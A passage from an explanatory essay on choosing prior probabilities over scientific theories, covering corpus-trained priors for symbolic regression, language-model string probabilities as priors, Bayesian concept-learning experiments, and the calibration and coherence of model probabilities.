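4. For a combination that never occurs, back off to a shorter one. Here that means sharing out the leftover probability according to how common each symbol is overall.
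5. Where an operator has two branches, multiply the probability of the left symbol by the probability of the right symbol given the left one.
6. Multiply the results for the whole tree.

The researchers tried ignoring the parent node, using the parent, and using both the parent and the grandparent. Adding the parent changed the priors a lot and adding the grandparent changed them much less, so the researchers used only the parent.

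An invented corpus makes the effect on sines concrete. Suppose that no sine in it contains another sine, and that step 3 leaves 5% for symbols never seen there. If sines are 2% of all symbols, and the symbols never seen inside a sine are 40% of all symbols, then a sine inside a sine gets 5% × 2/40, or 0.25%. With plausible values for the other steps, the two equations compare like this:

| | $\sin(\sin(x_0+x_1))$ | $\sin(x_0)+\sin(x_1)$ |
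|---|---|---|
| Top of the tree | sine: 0.02 | plus: 0.2 |
| Next level | sine inside sine: 0.0025 | two sines under plus: 0.02 |
| Next level | plus inside sine: 0.1 | variable inside each sine: 0.3 × 0.3 |
| Bottom | two variables under plus: 0.2 | – |
| Product | 0.000001 | 0.00036 |

This prior makes the sum of sines 360 times more probable than the nested sine, an advantage of 8.5 bits. The two earlier priors gave it no advantage. The nested sine still has some probability, so enough data could make it the more probable of the two.

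Other researchers use old formulas only to steer the search. *Distilling Wikipedia mathematical knowledge into neural network models* (2021) trained a language model on Wikipedia formulas, and a search guided by it recovered equations more successfully. Bartlett and colleagues note that methods that generate candidates with a neural network typically choose among them by fit alone. A familiar form then makes an equation more likely to be generated but does not affect its final score.

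### Five benchmark equations

Bartlett and colleagues tested the priors on five standard benchmark equations. They added noise half as large as the natural variation in each equation's output, generated five datasets for each equation and sample size, and ranked every equation of up to eight nodes. Ranking by likelihood alone never put the true equation in the top two. The comparison below changes only the structural part of the prior:

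| True equation | Symbol-counting prior | Katz prior |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{x}$ | Always first | Often third |
| $1.57+2.43x$ | First, given enough data | First only with about 10,000 points |
| $-2.13+0.13\sin x$ | Almost always first | Almost always first |
| $1.3+0.13\sqrt{x}$ | First, given enough data | Never first |
| $213.81(1-e^{-0.547x})$ | Needs more data | First with less data |

The corpus prior won on one of the five equations. That equation describes something that rises quickly and levels off, like the voltage on a charging capacitor, and it resembles many formulas in science. The failure on $\sqrt{x}$ is more worrying because square roots are common. Second place often went to $x^{\theta}$, which includes the square root as a special case. Bartlett and colleagues think this happened because their corpus contains more powers than square roots, which would mean that a prior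 can penalise a true law because of the notation common in its corpus.

These benchmarks don't come from science, so judging a science prior mainly on them would be unfair. But most proposals for AI scientists would apply one prior to many fields, where mismatches between corpus and problem seem likely to be common.

### The expansion of the universe

A test on real data used 1,590 measurements of supernovae, exploding stars from which astronomers infer how fast the universe was expanding in the past. Let $x=1+z$, where $z$ is the redshift, the fraction by which expansion has stretched the light on its way to Earth. In the standard cosmological model, the Friedmann equation gives the square of the expansion rate as $\theta_0+\theta_1x^3$. The corpus did not include this equation.

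With the symbol-counting prior, $\theta_0x^x$ ranked first. Desmond reports that 36 equations ranked above the Friedmann equation, which was 7.1 bits behind the leader, or odds of 136 to 1. The prior alone had put $\theta_0x^x$ 9.7 bits ahead, so the data and the penalty for the constants together slightly favoured the Friedmann equation, but not by enough to overcome the prior.

When Bartlett and colleagues switched to the Katz prior, $x^x$ disappeared from the top four. The new top equation was equivalent to $(2x^2+1)/\theta_0$, and the Friedmann equation rose to fourth, 2.5 bits behind (about 5.6 to 1). Familiarity with past equations helped here, even though the corpus didn't contain the Friedmann equation. But the prior also favoured dividing by $\theta_0$ in the top equation over multiplying by it, at odds of 1.5 to 1, although the two versions describe the same theory.

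The change of prior makes little difference to predictions about more supernovae of the same kind. If matter makes up a third of the universe's energy, and $x^x$ and the Friedmann equation are both scaled to equal 1 today, their expansions in redshift $z$ both begin $1+z+z^2$. They differ by 2.5% at a redshift of 0.5, but at a redshift of 9, $x^x$ gives ten billion and the Friedmann equation gives 334.

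Desmond describes another case, about gravity in galaxies, in which the researchers could check the posterior against a known answer. Using the symbol-counting prior, they found a probability of about 1 that the observed acceleration of stars and gas levels off at a constant as the pull of the visible matter gets very weak. They then made artificial data from a law in which the acceleration keeps falling towards zero. From these data, which didn't extend to pulls that weak, the analysis again gave a probability of about 1 that the acceleration levels off, which was wrong.

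### Three numbers about the early universe

The prior matters even more for inflation, a proposed burst of extremely fast expansion just after the Big Bang. Physicists want to know the potential, a formula for the energy of the field $\phi$ that drove inflation. They have effectively three numbers to test a candidate formula with, and one is only an upper limit.

With the symbol-counting prior, the best formula was $\exp(-\exp(\exp(\exp(\phi))))$ for both sets of allowed operators. It has six nodes but only three different symbols, so encoding its structure takes only 9.5 bits. Desmond thinks it is unlikely to come from a sensible theory of particle physics. *Optimal Inflationary Potentials* (2023) repeated the analysis with a Katz prior trained on the *Encyclopaedia Inflationaris*, a collection of nearly all the potentials theorists have published. The best formula was then $\theta_0(\theta_1+\log(\phi)^2)$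 with one set of operators and $\theta_0\phi^{\theta_1/\phi}$ with the other.

The new formulas look more reasonable, but this corpus is a weaker guide than the Feynman lectures. Experiments have confirmed most of the laws in a physics textbook, whereas the potentials in the encyclopaedia are rival proposals for the same thing, so most of them must be wrong. A prior trained on them measures resemblance to what theorists write, which *Optimal Inflationary Potentials* openly uses as a stand-in for physical motivation. With so little data, any habits these theorists share pass almost unchanged into the posterior.

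### The range allowed for each constant

An equation with adjustable constants also needs a prior over their values. This prior can change how the equations rank, because each equation's likelihood is averaged over the possible values of its constants. Suppose each constant could be anywhere from −10 to 10, and the range is then widened to between −1,000 and 1,000. If the data already confine the constants to values well inside the old range, their estimates stay the same. But the average now includes a hundred times as many values for each constant, nearly all of which fit badly, so each constant lowers the equation's likelihood by a factor of 100, or 6.6 bits. An equation with two more constants than another therefore drops 13.3 bits relative to it, or 10,000 to 1, even though the range may have been picked for convenience.

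People can sometimes choose sensible ranges for the constants in one equation, but not in millions of computer-generated ones. Bartlett and colleagues tried the *fractional Bayes factor*, which uses a small fraction of the information in the data to narrow each constant's range and the rest to compare the equations, so the original width cancels out. They set the fraction to $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ data points, which is 2.5% in the supernova analysis. The penalty for each constant is then 2.7 bits, half the 5.3 bits of the usual approximation.

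Someone still has to choose the fraction, and the remedy changed the supernova ranking again. With the Katz prior unchanged, the top-ranked expression became $|\theta_0|^{1/(\theta_1+2x)}$, and the Friedmann equation dropped out of the top four. In a closely related version of the calculation, the Friedmann equation was fourth. Bartlett and colleagues found the new top expression unappealing. They suggest that the Katz prior may not have penalized it enough because the model uses so few symbols at a time, or because such models assign too much probability to an unseen combination of two common parts.

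A learned sampler has the same sensitivity. *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (Boussif, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2026) trained a network with the trajectory balance loss to produce equations together with the values of their constants. The reward includes the prior on those values, so the prior's width affects how often the network should produce each equation. The sampler was competitive on a benchmark of physics equations, and its averaged predictions beat those of a sequential Monte Carlo method in the noisiest setting.

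### What an unfamiliar law needs

How much a low prior hurts a true law depends on the noise as well as the amount of data. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, compared the true law with the prior's favourite equation, a constant. On average, the constant overtakes the true law when the standard deviation of the noise reaches

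$$s=\sqrt{\frac{V}{2^{2B/N}\,N^{(a-1)/N}-1}}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the true law's output over the range studied, $B$ is its prior disadvantage in bits, $N$ is the number of data points and $a$ is the number of adjustable constants in the law.

Suppose a law has two constants, an output variance of 1 and 100 data points. If the prior puts it 10 bits behind a constant function, the law can still come out ahead up to a noise level of 2.2. If its form is unfamiliar and it starts 30 bits behind, that limit falls to 1.3, and the law would need about 255 points to tolerate noise of 2.2. A familiar form has the opposite effect, letting the law tolerate more noise or need fewer points. These figures are optimistic, since some other equation may overtake the true law first.

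In experiments with 40 datasets at each noise level, the observed limit was close to the one the formula predicts. For one law with 100 data points, another equation had a higher posterior than the true one on some datasets once noise reached about 0.6, and on nearly all of them above 2. Predictions got worse mainly around this transition, where many different equations had similar posteriors. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo report that this is usually the case for real datasets, which is a good reason to average over equations rather than pick one.

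The main experiments drew their true laws from the prior itself, so they didn't test laws of an unfamiliar kind. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo acknowledge that their method gives the best possible average performance only when the prior matches the distribution the laws come from. Nobody knows that distribution for the laws of nature, and a corpus contains only the laws that people have found and written down.

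Some designers go further and forbid unfamiliar forms. Boussif and colleagues rule out nested trigonometric functions, nested exponentials, and redundant forms such as the square of a square root. This makes the search much faster and would exclude the strange inflation formula. But an FM radio signal is a sine wave with another sine inside it, so a ban that applied at every depth would give the correct description a prior of zero. In *Are you sure?*, Reuter and Olivetti de Franca (2026) class the risk that the search space lacks the true equation as a separate kind of uncertainty. It can't be detected from the posterior over the remaining equations, because their probabilities add up to 1 whether or not the true one is among them.

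## Scoring theories written in natural language

A grammar for equations leaves out any theory that its designer didn't allow for. English is much less restrictive and can express theories about diseases or economies that nobody would write as a formula. But nobody can list all the sentences of English, and there is no obvious rule for weighting them. A pretrained language model supplies such a rule, because it assigns a probability to every string of text.

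### From token probabilities to a prior

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, a model outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, write the probability of a whole string as the product of these numbers, with one more factor for stopping at the end. For a theory $\tau$ with tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$, following a prompt $c$, this gives

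$$P(\tau\mid c)=P(\text{stop}\mid c,w_1,\dots,w_n)\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t\mid c,w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Suppose the prompt is "The number is" and the theory is "a power of two". The model might give "a" a probability of 1/4, "power" 1/16, "of" nearly 1, "two" 1/2, and stopping there 1/2. The product is about 1/256, or 8 bits. For "a power of two except 32", the model has to continue after "two", perhaps with probabilities of 1/128 for "except", 1/16 for "32" and 1/2 for stopping. That theory takes about 19 bits, so the plain rule has a prior advantage of 11 bits, the same as under the Elias gamma code.

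Without the stopping factor, the product would be the total probability of all texts that begin with "a power of two", including the one with the exception. The factor also ensures that the probabilities of all strings add up to at most 1, as they do for a prefix code. String probability is therefore a description-length prior with the language model as the description language. A theory has a short description if the model assigns high probability to its wording.

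### Length, wording and prompt

A more careful author might add "as long as the pressure on them stays the same" to the theory "metals expand when heated". If every word is one token and takes 3 bits to encode, those ten extra words add 30 bits, which makes the careful version's prior about a billion times lower. Offsetting that would take 11 observations that each favor the careful version by 2.84 bits, or about a thousand that each favor it by 0.029 bits.

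Some penalty is reasonable, because the longer theory has an extra condition. But "at constant pressure" expresses the same condition in three words and adds only 9 bits. The two careful versions make identical predictions, yet the shorter one has a prior two million times higher.

In practice, the number of bits varies from token to token instead of always being 3. "Of" adds almost none after "power", while a rare name can add many. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give the example that "He went to the store" should be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store" simply because people seldom write about anyone called Cordelia. Similarly, a theory about an obscure enzyme gets a lower prior than the same theory about a famous one.

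Different wordings of one idea also compete for probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) describes this problem in multiple-choice questions, where "computer" loses probability to "PC" even though either would be a correct answer. Suppose a model gives one theory a total of 30%, spread evenly over six wordings, and gives its rival 10%, all on a single wording. Scoring one sentence per theory then favors the rival, 10% to 5%. A theory with many wordings loses weight under this method, whereas in the earlier examples with equations and graphs, such a theory gained weight because the sampler counted each spelling separately.

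The prompt also affects a theory's score. After "A gardener in Arizona explained why the lawn was wet", a good model should assign the sprinkler a higher probability than rain, and it may well reverse that ranking if the gardener is in Scotland. Here the prompt supplies relevant background knowledge. But a theory's score can also change by several bits depending on how well its phrasing matches the style of the examples in the prompt. If the prompt includes the data, theories that fit the data already have a higher "prior", and multiplying by the likelihood counts the same evidence twice.

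### What the repairs break

The simplest way to correct for length is to divide a theory's total bits by its number of tokens. At 3 bits per token, "metals expand when heated" and its fourteen-word version then tie. But this rewards padding. Adding fourteen words of predictable boilerplate to the longer version, at half a bit each, lowers its average from 3 bits to 1.75, so it ranks higher without predicting anything new. The scores also stop being a prior over all sentences, because infinitely many sentences average 3 bits per token and each would get a weight of 1/8, so the weights have no finite sum. Averaging is equivalent to giving each theory its own temperature, equal to its length in tokens.

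A second correction subtracts each word's general frequency, which removes the handicap on rare words but can easily give them an advantage. For example, the abandoned eighteenth-century theory "metals release phlogiston when they burn" can score higher than "metals release heat when they burn", because "phlogiston" is rare elsewhere but predictable in this sentence. If "heat" is one word in 8,000 of ordinary text (13 bits) and the model gives it a probability of 1/4 here (2 bits), it gains 11 bits. If "phlogiston" is one word in a hundred million (27 bits) and the model gives it 1/8 (3 bits), it gains 24 bits.

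Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested both corrections on the simpler task of telling grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones. The corrections helped somewhat, but no score they tried ranked a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one more than 75% of the time (guessing would give 50%). When the two sentences were closely matched, the models scored the grammatical one higher about 80% of the time. String probabilities are easiest to interpret when two sentences differ in only one respect, but rival scientific theories usually differ in several.

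Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing an answer's probability given the question by its probability in a general prompt for the same kind of task. This suits multiple-choice questions, but Bayes' rule shows why it can't supply a prior:

$$\frac{P(\tau\mid x)}{P(\tau)}=\frac{P(x\mid\tau)}{P(x)}$$

Because $x$ is the question, $P(x)$ is the same for every answer, so the score ranks answers by their likelihood alone. The division removes the prior along with the effects of wording.

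Another approach is to make the model put more of its probability on the listed answers, but this does not always improve accuracy (*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, 2023). The paper also shows that competition between wordings can't have changed which answer ranks first if the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two answers. This condition will almost never hold for theories written as full sentences, because the unlisted wordings have nearly all the probability.

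The sound fix is to add up the probabilities of all the wordings of a theory, but nobody can list them all in English. For programs, Chan and Cotterell add up the probabilities of those that give the same outputs on a finite set of test inputs. This works as long as the test inputs cover the cases that matter. If the test inputs are the numbers 1 to 100, "powers of two" and "powers of two below 100" count as one theory, although they disagree about 128.

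Zhang and colleagues, who had no access to their model's probabilities, start by asking it for theories at several temperatures, and they include a first batch of data in each request. The starting theories are therefore a sample from a prior that temperature has flattened or sharpened and that is already conditioned on some of the evidence.

### Likely to be written and likely to be true

A language model learns to predict text, so the probability it assigns to a sentence estimates how likely people are to write that sentence. A Bayesian prior should instead be the probability that the theory is true. Even a perfect correction for length and paraphrase would leave this larger problem unsolved.

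Hu, Wilcox and colleagues split a string's probability into how often people express a given message and how often they make errors in expressing it. For example, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, assigned a lower probability to the correct sentence "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". People mostly write about one moon, and this outweighed the grammatical mistake. On Mars, which has two moons, the plural sentence would often be true, but the model's probabilities would still reflect what people on Earth write.

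The probability a language model assigns to a theory's wording is correlated with the probability that the theory is true, presumably because scientists write more about theories that have worked. But the false claim that "we use only 10% of our brains" is also common in text, partly because people quote it to correct it. A true theory that nobody has thought of yet may need a sentence unlike any in the training data, so the model may assign it a low probability.

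Ranking statements by string probability can also contradict logic. "Rain or a hose wet the lawn" is at least as likely to be true as "rain wet the lawn", since it is true whenever the shorter statement is, but its string probability may well be lower because it contains more words. Asking the model to state the probability that a theory is true at least targets the right quantity, though the answer is useful only if it is well calibrated.

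### Ellis's method and the number game

The number-game model by Ellis, whose likelihood appeared earlier, set a pattern for using a language model in this way. It separates suggesting a theory from weighting it:

1. Codex, a language model trained on code, reads the example numbers and completes the phrase "The number is". It does this up to 100 times.
2. A program removes duplicate answers.
3. Codex translates each remaining answer into Python, and running the code on 1 to 100 shows which numbers belong.
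4. The program multiplies each theory's prior by its likelihood and averages the theories' predictions.

Removing duplicate theories is a substitute for dividing by the proposal probability, which is unavailable for some of the best models. If Codex generates "even" forty times, the rule still counts once, so the proposals determine which theories are in the pool but not their weights. On number concepts, removing duplicates worked slightly better than proper importance sampling. It removes only exact repeats, though, so "even" and "divisible by two" can both stay in the pool.

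Ellis tried two priors. The *pretrained prior* is the string probability from CodeGen, a model with 350 million parameters, after a short prompt about number concepts. The *tuned prior* starts from a small network that turns a sentence into a list of 384 numbers, $\phi(\tau)$, with similar lists for sentences of similar meaning. The prior is then

$$P(\tau)\propto\exp\big(\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)\big)$$

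where $\theta$ is another list of 384 numbers, chosen so that the model's final predictions match human judgements as closely as possible. Nobody has to ask people which theories they had in mind. The fitting adjusts the weights on theories until the averaged answers agree with people's answers.

This should make the prior less sensitive to wording, because paraphrases have similar features and so get similar weights. However, the weights no longer form a prior over all English sentences. The features stay within a fixed range however long a sentence is, so the weights don't shrink toward zero as sentences get longer, and their sum over all sentences is infinite. The method still works because it compares only the theories in a finite pool.

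Eight people rated, on a scale of 1 to 7, how likely various numbers were to belong with the examples. With 50 to 100 proposals, the pretrained prior fit the average ratings decently. With 100 proposals, the tuned prior explained about 95% of their variation. Replacing English with Python made the fit significantly worse, even with a tuned prior over the code. Proposing rules without looking at the examples also gave a poor fit.

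Other systems needed many more theories. Tenenbaum's original model considered over 5,000, and DreamCoder, a program-learning system, considered about 10,000 and still fitted less well. Ellis also replaced Codex with Llama 2, an open model that is presumably weaker. Llama 2 translated rules into code just as well. Its proposals were worse than Codex's when there were few of them, but the gap nearly closed as the number increased.

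The tuned prior's 95% is less impressive than it looks, because the full model has about 400 adjustable numbers and the data cover only eight sets of examples. Ellis predicted each rating with a model fitted without it, but the fitting could still include other ratings for the same examples. Someone who knows how people rate 32 and 64 after seeing 16 can probably guess how they rate 8.

### Learning rules about shapes

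The second test used a much larger dataset, which other researchers had collected from 1,596 people learning 112 logical concepts. Each object was a circle, triangle or rectangle in one of three sizes and three colours. People saw one to five objects at a time, guessed which ones belonged to a hidden concept, and then learned the answer. Some concepts were as simple as "green triangles". Others, such as being the single largest object, depended on the rest of the group.

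GPT-4 proposed 100 rules after each batch. With the tuned prior, the model explained 81% of the variation in people's responses, far more than GPT-4 did when asked directly. Tuning was critical this time. Logical rules can take many grammatical forms, and Ellis reports that the pretrained prior was highly sensitive to them. CodeGen's prompt for this task also listed five sample rules, including "if it is large, then it must be yellow", so the prior may partly have measured how closely a rule resembled the samples.

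A rival model searched a formal language of 28 logical building blocks, chosen for this dataset, and made about a billion proposals. It fitted people's answers slightly less well than the English model did. Ellis then tested sixteen new people on two concepts that the formal language couldn't express: objects with the most common colour in the group, and objects with the least common. The English model predicted that people would learn the first after two batches and the second after four. They learned the first after two and the second after three. The formal model gave both concepts a probability of zero. This is good evidence that a prior over theories written in English is less likely to exclude a theory by accident.

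### Short English descriptions with Python code

Later work drops string probability and keeps a cruder preference for short descriptions. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) represents each theory as an English description and a Python program that implements it. The prior depends on the length of the description, and running the program gives the likelihood. GPT-4 proposes and revises the theories, and sequential Monte Carlo reweights them as examples arrive.

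The researchers used a different length penalty for each kind of task. The effect of adding ten words to a ten-word theory shows how much these differ from each other, and from a string probability at 3 bits per word:

| Prior | Weight of a theory with $n$ words | Cost of going from 10 to 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| String probability | $2^{-3n}$ | 30 bits (a billion to one) |
| Number concepts | $e^{-n}$ | 14.4 bits (22,000 to one) |
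| Zendo, a game about shapes | $1/n^2$ | 2 bits (4 to one) |
| List functions | $1/\text{length}$ | 1 bit (2 to one) |

The last three can't be priors over all English sentences. Even a three-word vocabulary gives $3^n$ strings of $n$ words, so the total weight under the $e^{-n}$ rule is infinite. They are usable only because GPT-4 has already narrowed the candidates to a small pool. The algorithm treats everything in the pool as equally likely to have been proposed and gives everything outside it zero weight, so much of the effective prior comes from GPT-4's choice of what to suggest.

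This is clearest for the list functions, 250 hidden rules for turning one list of numbers into another, which people had tried to work out from examples. An earlier system searched a custom programming language, considering up to 500,000 programs for each new example. With just 5 proposals, the English-and-Python model was much better at predicting which rules people would find easy or hard. It also matched people's learning curves best on 70 of the 100 rules in that comparison. However, the declared prior can't have contributed much, because there were only five candidates and it penalized doubling a description's length by one bit, so the result is mainly evidence that GPT-4 makes good proposals.

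In the number-concept experiment, the order of the examples affected which rule people inferred. People who saw 30, 31 and 33 first tended to conclude that the rule was "numbers around 30", and they kept that rule even after seeing 24, 21, 36 and 39. When 31 came near the end instead, they settled on multiples of three and ignored 31. The model reproduced both effects with a population of 70 theories. People who had to memorise other numbers at the same time held on to their first idea more strongly, and the model reproduced this too when its population was cut to 20 theories.

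An exact Bayesian posterior would show neither effect. If the examples are independent draws, their likelihoods multiply to the same product in any order. Order matters here because the population is small, so a theory that does badly on the early examples can drop out before reaching later ones that would have supported it. This is desirable in a model of human psychology, but it means that a system meant to estimate the posterior can miss a mode.

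In Zendo, players build arrangements of coloured shapes and learn whether each one follows a secret rule. After seven such experiments, they judge eight new arrangements. The model chose experiments that would best distinguish between its current theories, and it fitted people's judgements better than a Bayesian model designed for the game. Like people, it did better on arrangements that break the rule than on ones that follow it. Piriyakulkij and colleagues found that giving the model more computation eventually made it less like the human players.

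### Token counts as program length

Barber, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, stay closer to the idea of a program-length prior. They asked GPT-4 for several English rules explaining how one small grid of colours turns into another, and counted the tokens in each rule as a stand-in for the length of a program. Instead of halving a rule's weight for every extra bit, they used a straight line from the shortest candidate to the longest:

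$$\text{simplicity}=1-\frac{L-L_{\min}}{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens. If the candidates have 20, 40 and 60 tokens, they get 1, 0.5 and 0. Adding a useless fourth candidate with 100 tokens raises the 60-token rule from 0 to 0.5, so a theory's prior depends on what else GPT-4 happened to suggest. Read literally, the formula gives the longest candidate no weight even when it fits perfectly. In practice the lowest reported weights were slightly above zero, so the software presumably applies a floor. But two of these near-zero weights, 0.021 and 0.008, went to rules that were tied for second-best fit to the data.

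The method multiplies a rule's simplicity by the share of grid cells it gets right. That share can't exceed 1, however many examples there are, so evidence doesn't accumulate as it does in a real likelihood. A rule that gets 90% of cells right is only 0.03 bits ahead of one that gets 88%, no matter how many cells are scored, so more data never reduces the prior's influence.

Barber and colleagues compared this with ordinary Bayesian averaging under equal priors. On three puzzles, their method got 64%, 100% and 60% of cells right, and the Bayesian average got 48%, 100% and 64%. Each grid has only 25 cells, so their method got four more cells right on the first puzzle and one fewer on the third. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that the results are sensitive to tokenization and prompt design. The experiment shows that people can build such a ranking, but it's much too small to show that counting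 tokens makes a good prior.

### Agreeing with people and finding the truth

Most of these experiments measure how well a model predicts human answers. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) applies the same test to the answers of language models with no added Bayesian machinery. Bazigaran and Sohn gave o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, 255 sets of examples from the number game and asked it about every number from 1 to 100. They then checked which version of a Bayesian model best described its answers, using a measure of difference that runs from 0 (identical) to 1.

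| Version of the Bayesian model | Difference from people | Difference from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted prior, averaging over theories | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| No prior, best-fitting theory only | 0.66 | 0.42 |

People behaved roughly as if they had a prior and averaged over theories, while the language model behaved more as if it had no prior. When shown a single number, the model mostly answered that only that number belonged, and this is the theory with the highest likelihood. It also relied more on mathematical rules, whereas people sometimes accept any number close to the examples. Newer models may well differ, but the result suggests that a model's direct answers need not reflect the prior implied by its string probabilities.

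A model can match people's judgments without those judgments being correct. Ellis points out that the number game has no correct answer to whether 30 belongs with 60. On the shape concepts, which do have correct answers, the version of the model tuned to imitate people was within 3% of human accuracy. Tuning the prior for accuracy instead made the model slightly better than people at the task but worse at predicting their responses. The difference was small, probably because people are already good at such concepts.

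Even tests that score correct answers are easier for these priors than science would be. People invented the hidden rules for the shapes, the lists, Zendo and the coloured grids, and generally chose rules that other people could understand. A prior that favours what people write, or what they find natural, starts with an advantage on such rules. Nobody chose the laws governing a protein or a climate to be understandable, and the correct theory may take people a long time to describe.

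## Whether a language model's prior is calibrated and coherent

A language model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often its theories turn out to be true. Of a hundred theories it gives a probability of 70%, about seventy should be true, and the same match should hold at every other level. Its probabilities are *coherent* if they obey the rules of probability, so that rain and no rain, for example, add up to 100%. A forecaster who says 90% for rain and 10% for no rain every day is coherent, but badly calibrated in a town where it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who says 30% for rain and 70% for no rain every day is calibrated and coherent there, but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. So it also matters whether a model *ranks* well, by giving true statements higher probabilities than false ones.

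A single theory is either true or false, so testers can check calibration only over a large collection of theories. The result therefore depends on which collection they pick.

### A prior over Python programs

Chan and Cotterell tested string probability on theories whose truth they could check. Each problem has a hidden Python function. The learner starts with one or more examples of what the function returns, then chooses further inputs and sees the outputs:

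1. A language model reads the starting examples and writes 64 programs. The prior of a program is its string probability after this prompt.
2. The learner discards programs that contradict the examples, and groups the rest by their outputs on 64 test inputs.
3. It picks the test input on which the groups' weighted predictions are most evenly split, because that answer should be the most informative.
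4. It discards the programs that got the answer wrong. If too few remain, the model writes more with the new examples in its prompt, and the learner reweights them to correct for the changed prompt.
5. It stops when one group has more than half of the weight, and returns a program from that group.

Suppose the hidden function returns yes for 64, and three groups remain: "power of two" with 40% of the weight, "even" with 30% and "below 100" with 30%. For the input 6, "power of two" predicts no and the others predict yes, a 40–60 split. For 3, only "below 100" predicts yes, a 30–70 split. Testing 6 is better because its split is closer to 50–50. If the true rule is "even", the function returns yes for 6, which leaves "even" and "below 100" with 50% each. Testing 3 next returns no, which leaves only "even".

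Chan and Cotterell prove a limit on the number of questions. If the most probable answer to a question has a probability of 0.6, then whatever the answer is, it multiplies the true group's weight by at least 1/0.6, a gain of 0.74 bits. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest such guaranteed gain among the questions asked, and let $p$ be the true group's prior, assuming that it is at most 1/2. The number of questions is then at most

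$$\left\lfloor\frac{1}{\gamma}\log_2\frac{1}{2p}\right\rfloor+1$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. In the example, $p=0.3$ and $\gamma=0.74$, so the limit is two questions, which is how many it took. A true group with a prior of one in a thousand needs at most nine questions if each guarantees a full bit. This is the earlier division of a prior disadvantage by the bits gained per observation, except that the learner now gets to choose informative observations.

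The exact version of the method returns a wrong program if and only if some group with a higher prior than the true one fits every answer so far. Answers only eliminate groups, so the remaining groups keep their prior ratios. If "even" had started with 60% of the weight, the learner would have stopped without asking anything. That would have been a mistake when the true rule was "power of two", and one question about 6 could have prevented it.

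Stopping early is reasonable if the prior is calibrated, because "even" would then be right in 60% of such cases. Chan and Cotterell prove that when the hidden functions are distributed according to the prior, a group's final weight equals its probability of being right.

### Too confident too early

The hidden functions came from CodeARC, a benchmark of 1,114 Python functions of 2 to 74 lines, taken from programming exercises and competitions. The benchmark gives each function a generic name, because the real name might give away what the function does. The learner could see at most 30 examples, including the 1 or 10 it started with. Chan and Cotterell compared their Bayesian method with the benchmark's own agent, in which the same language model chooses the inputs and decides when to stop. The agent could also check up to two candidate programs and get a counterexample if one was wrong,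 whereas the Bayesian method submitted only one program.

| Model | Agent, 1 starting example | Bayesian method, 1 | Agent, 10 starting examples | Bayesian method, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 13.4% | 16.6% | 12.5% | 17.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 12.9% | 21.2% | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.8% | 22.9% | 15.6% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.0% | 33.4% | 29.9% | 41.5% |
| Olmo3-7B | 6.4% | 24.0% | 11.3% | 33.2% |
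| Ministral-8B | 23.9% | 17.0% | 26.4% | 22.6% |

The largest gain was about 22 percentage points, for Olmo3-7B with ten starting examples. Ministral-8B did worse with the Bayesian method in both settings. All six models are small by current standards, so their accuracies are weak evidence of what the best models could do.

Choosing informative questions instead of random ones changed accuracy by at most six percentage points for any model. Its main benefit was that each run needed about one fewer example. Returning the top-ranked program without asking any questions was right 14% to 22% of the time.

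The prior was badly calibrated. For all six models, the group with the most prior weight was the true one far less often than that weight implied. In 34% to 63% of the runs with one starting example, depending on the model, one group came to hold more than half the weight and the returned program was wrong. Of all the runs in which a group passed half, only about 28% to 48% returned a correct program. With a calibrated prior, more than half should have. Some of the shortfall has other causes, since the learner had only a sample of programs and the final check searched for errors beyond the 64 test inputs. Runs that returned a program had seen fewer than three examples on average. In another 13% to 49% of runs, none of the sampled programs fitted all the answers, so the true program was a missing mode.

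Chan and Cotterell point out that the benchmark's functions may differ from the programs people would find plausible, and that the prior may be better calibrated for plausible programs. This is a fair defence of the models, since people who give a few examples would rarely want a function from an anonymous competition problem. Such calibration would not help much in science, though, where the target is the true theory, whether or not people find it plausible.

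### Do stated probabilities add up?

*Latent Coherence* tests whether stated probabilities, the numbers a model gives when asked how likely something is, fit together. It uses the comparison described earlier between a direct answer and an average over hidden causes. For an event $X$ with possible hidden causes $z$, the *law of total probability* requires the two to match:

$$P(X)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z)$$

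In one question, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the reader must judge from past reports whether one source, a newspaper, is careful or careless. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. The model estimated each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, so it couldn't adjust one estimate to fit another.

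Seven models answered 90 questions of this general kind. The table gives the gap, in log-odds, between the direct answer and the sum. A gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. Some questions came in three wordings, to separate random variation from contradictions that persist across wordings.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Average error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
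| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
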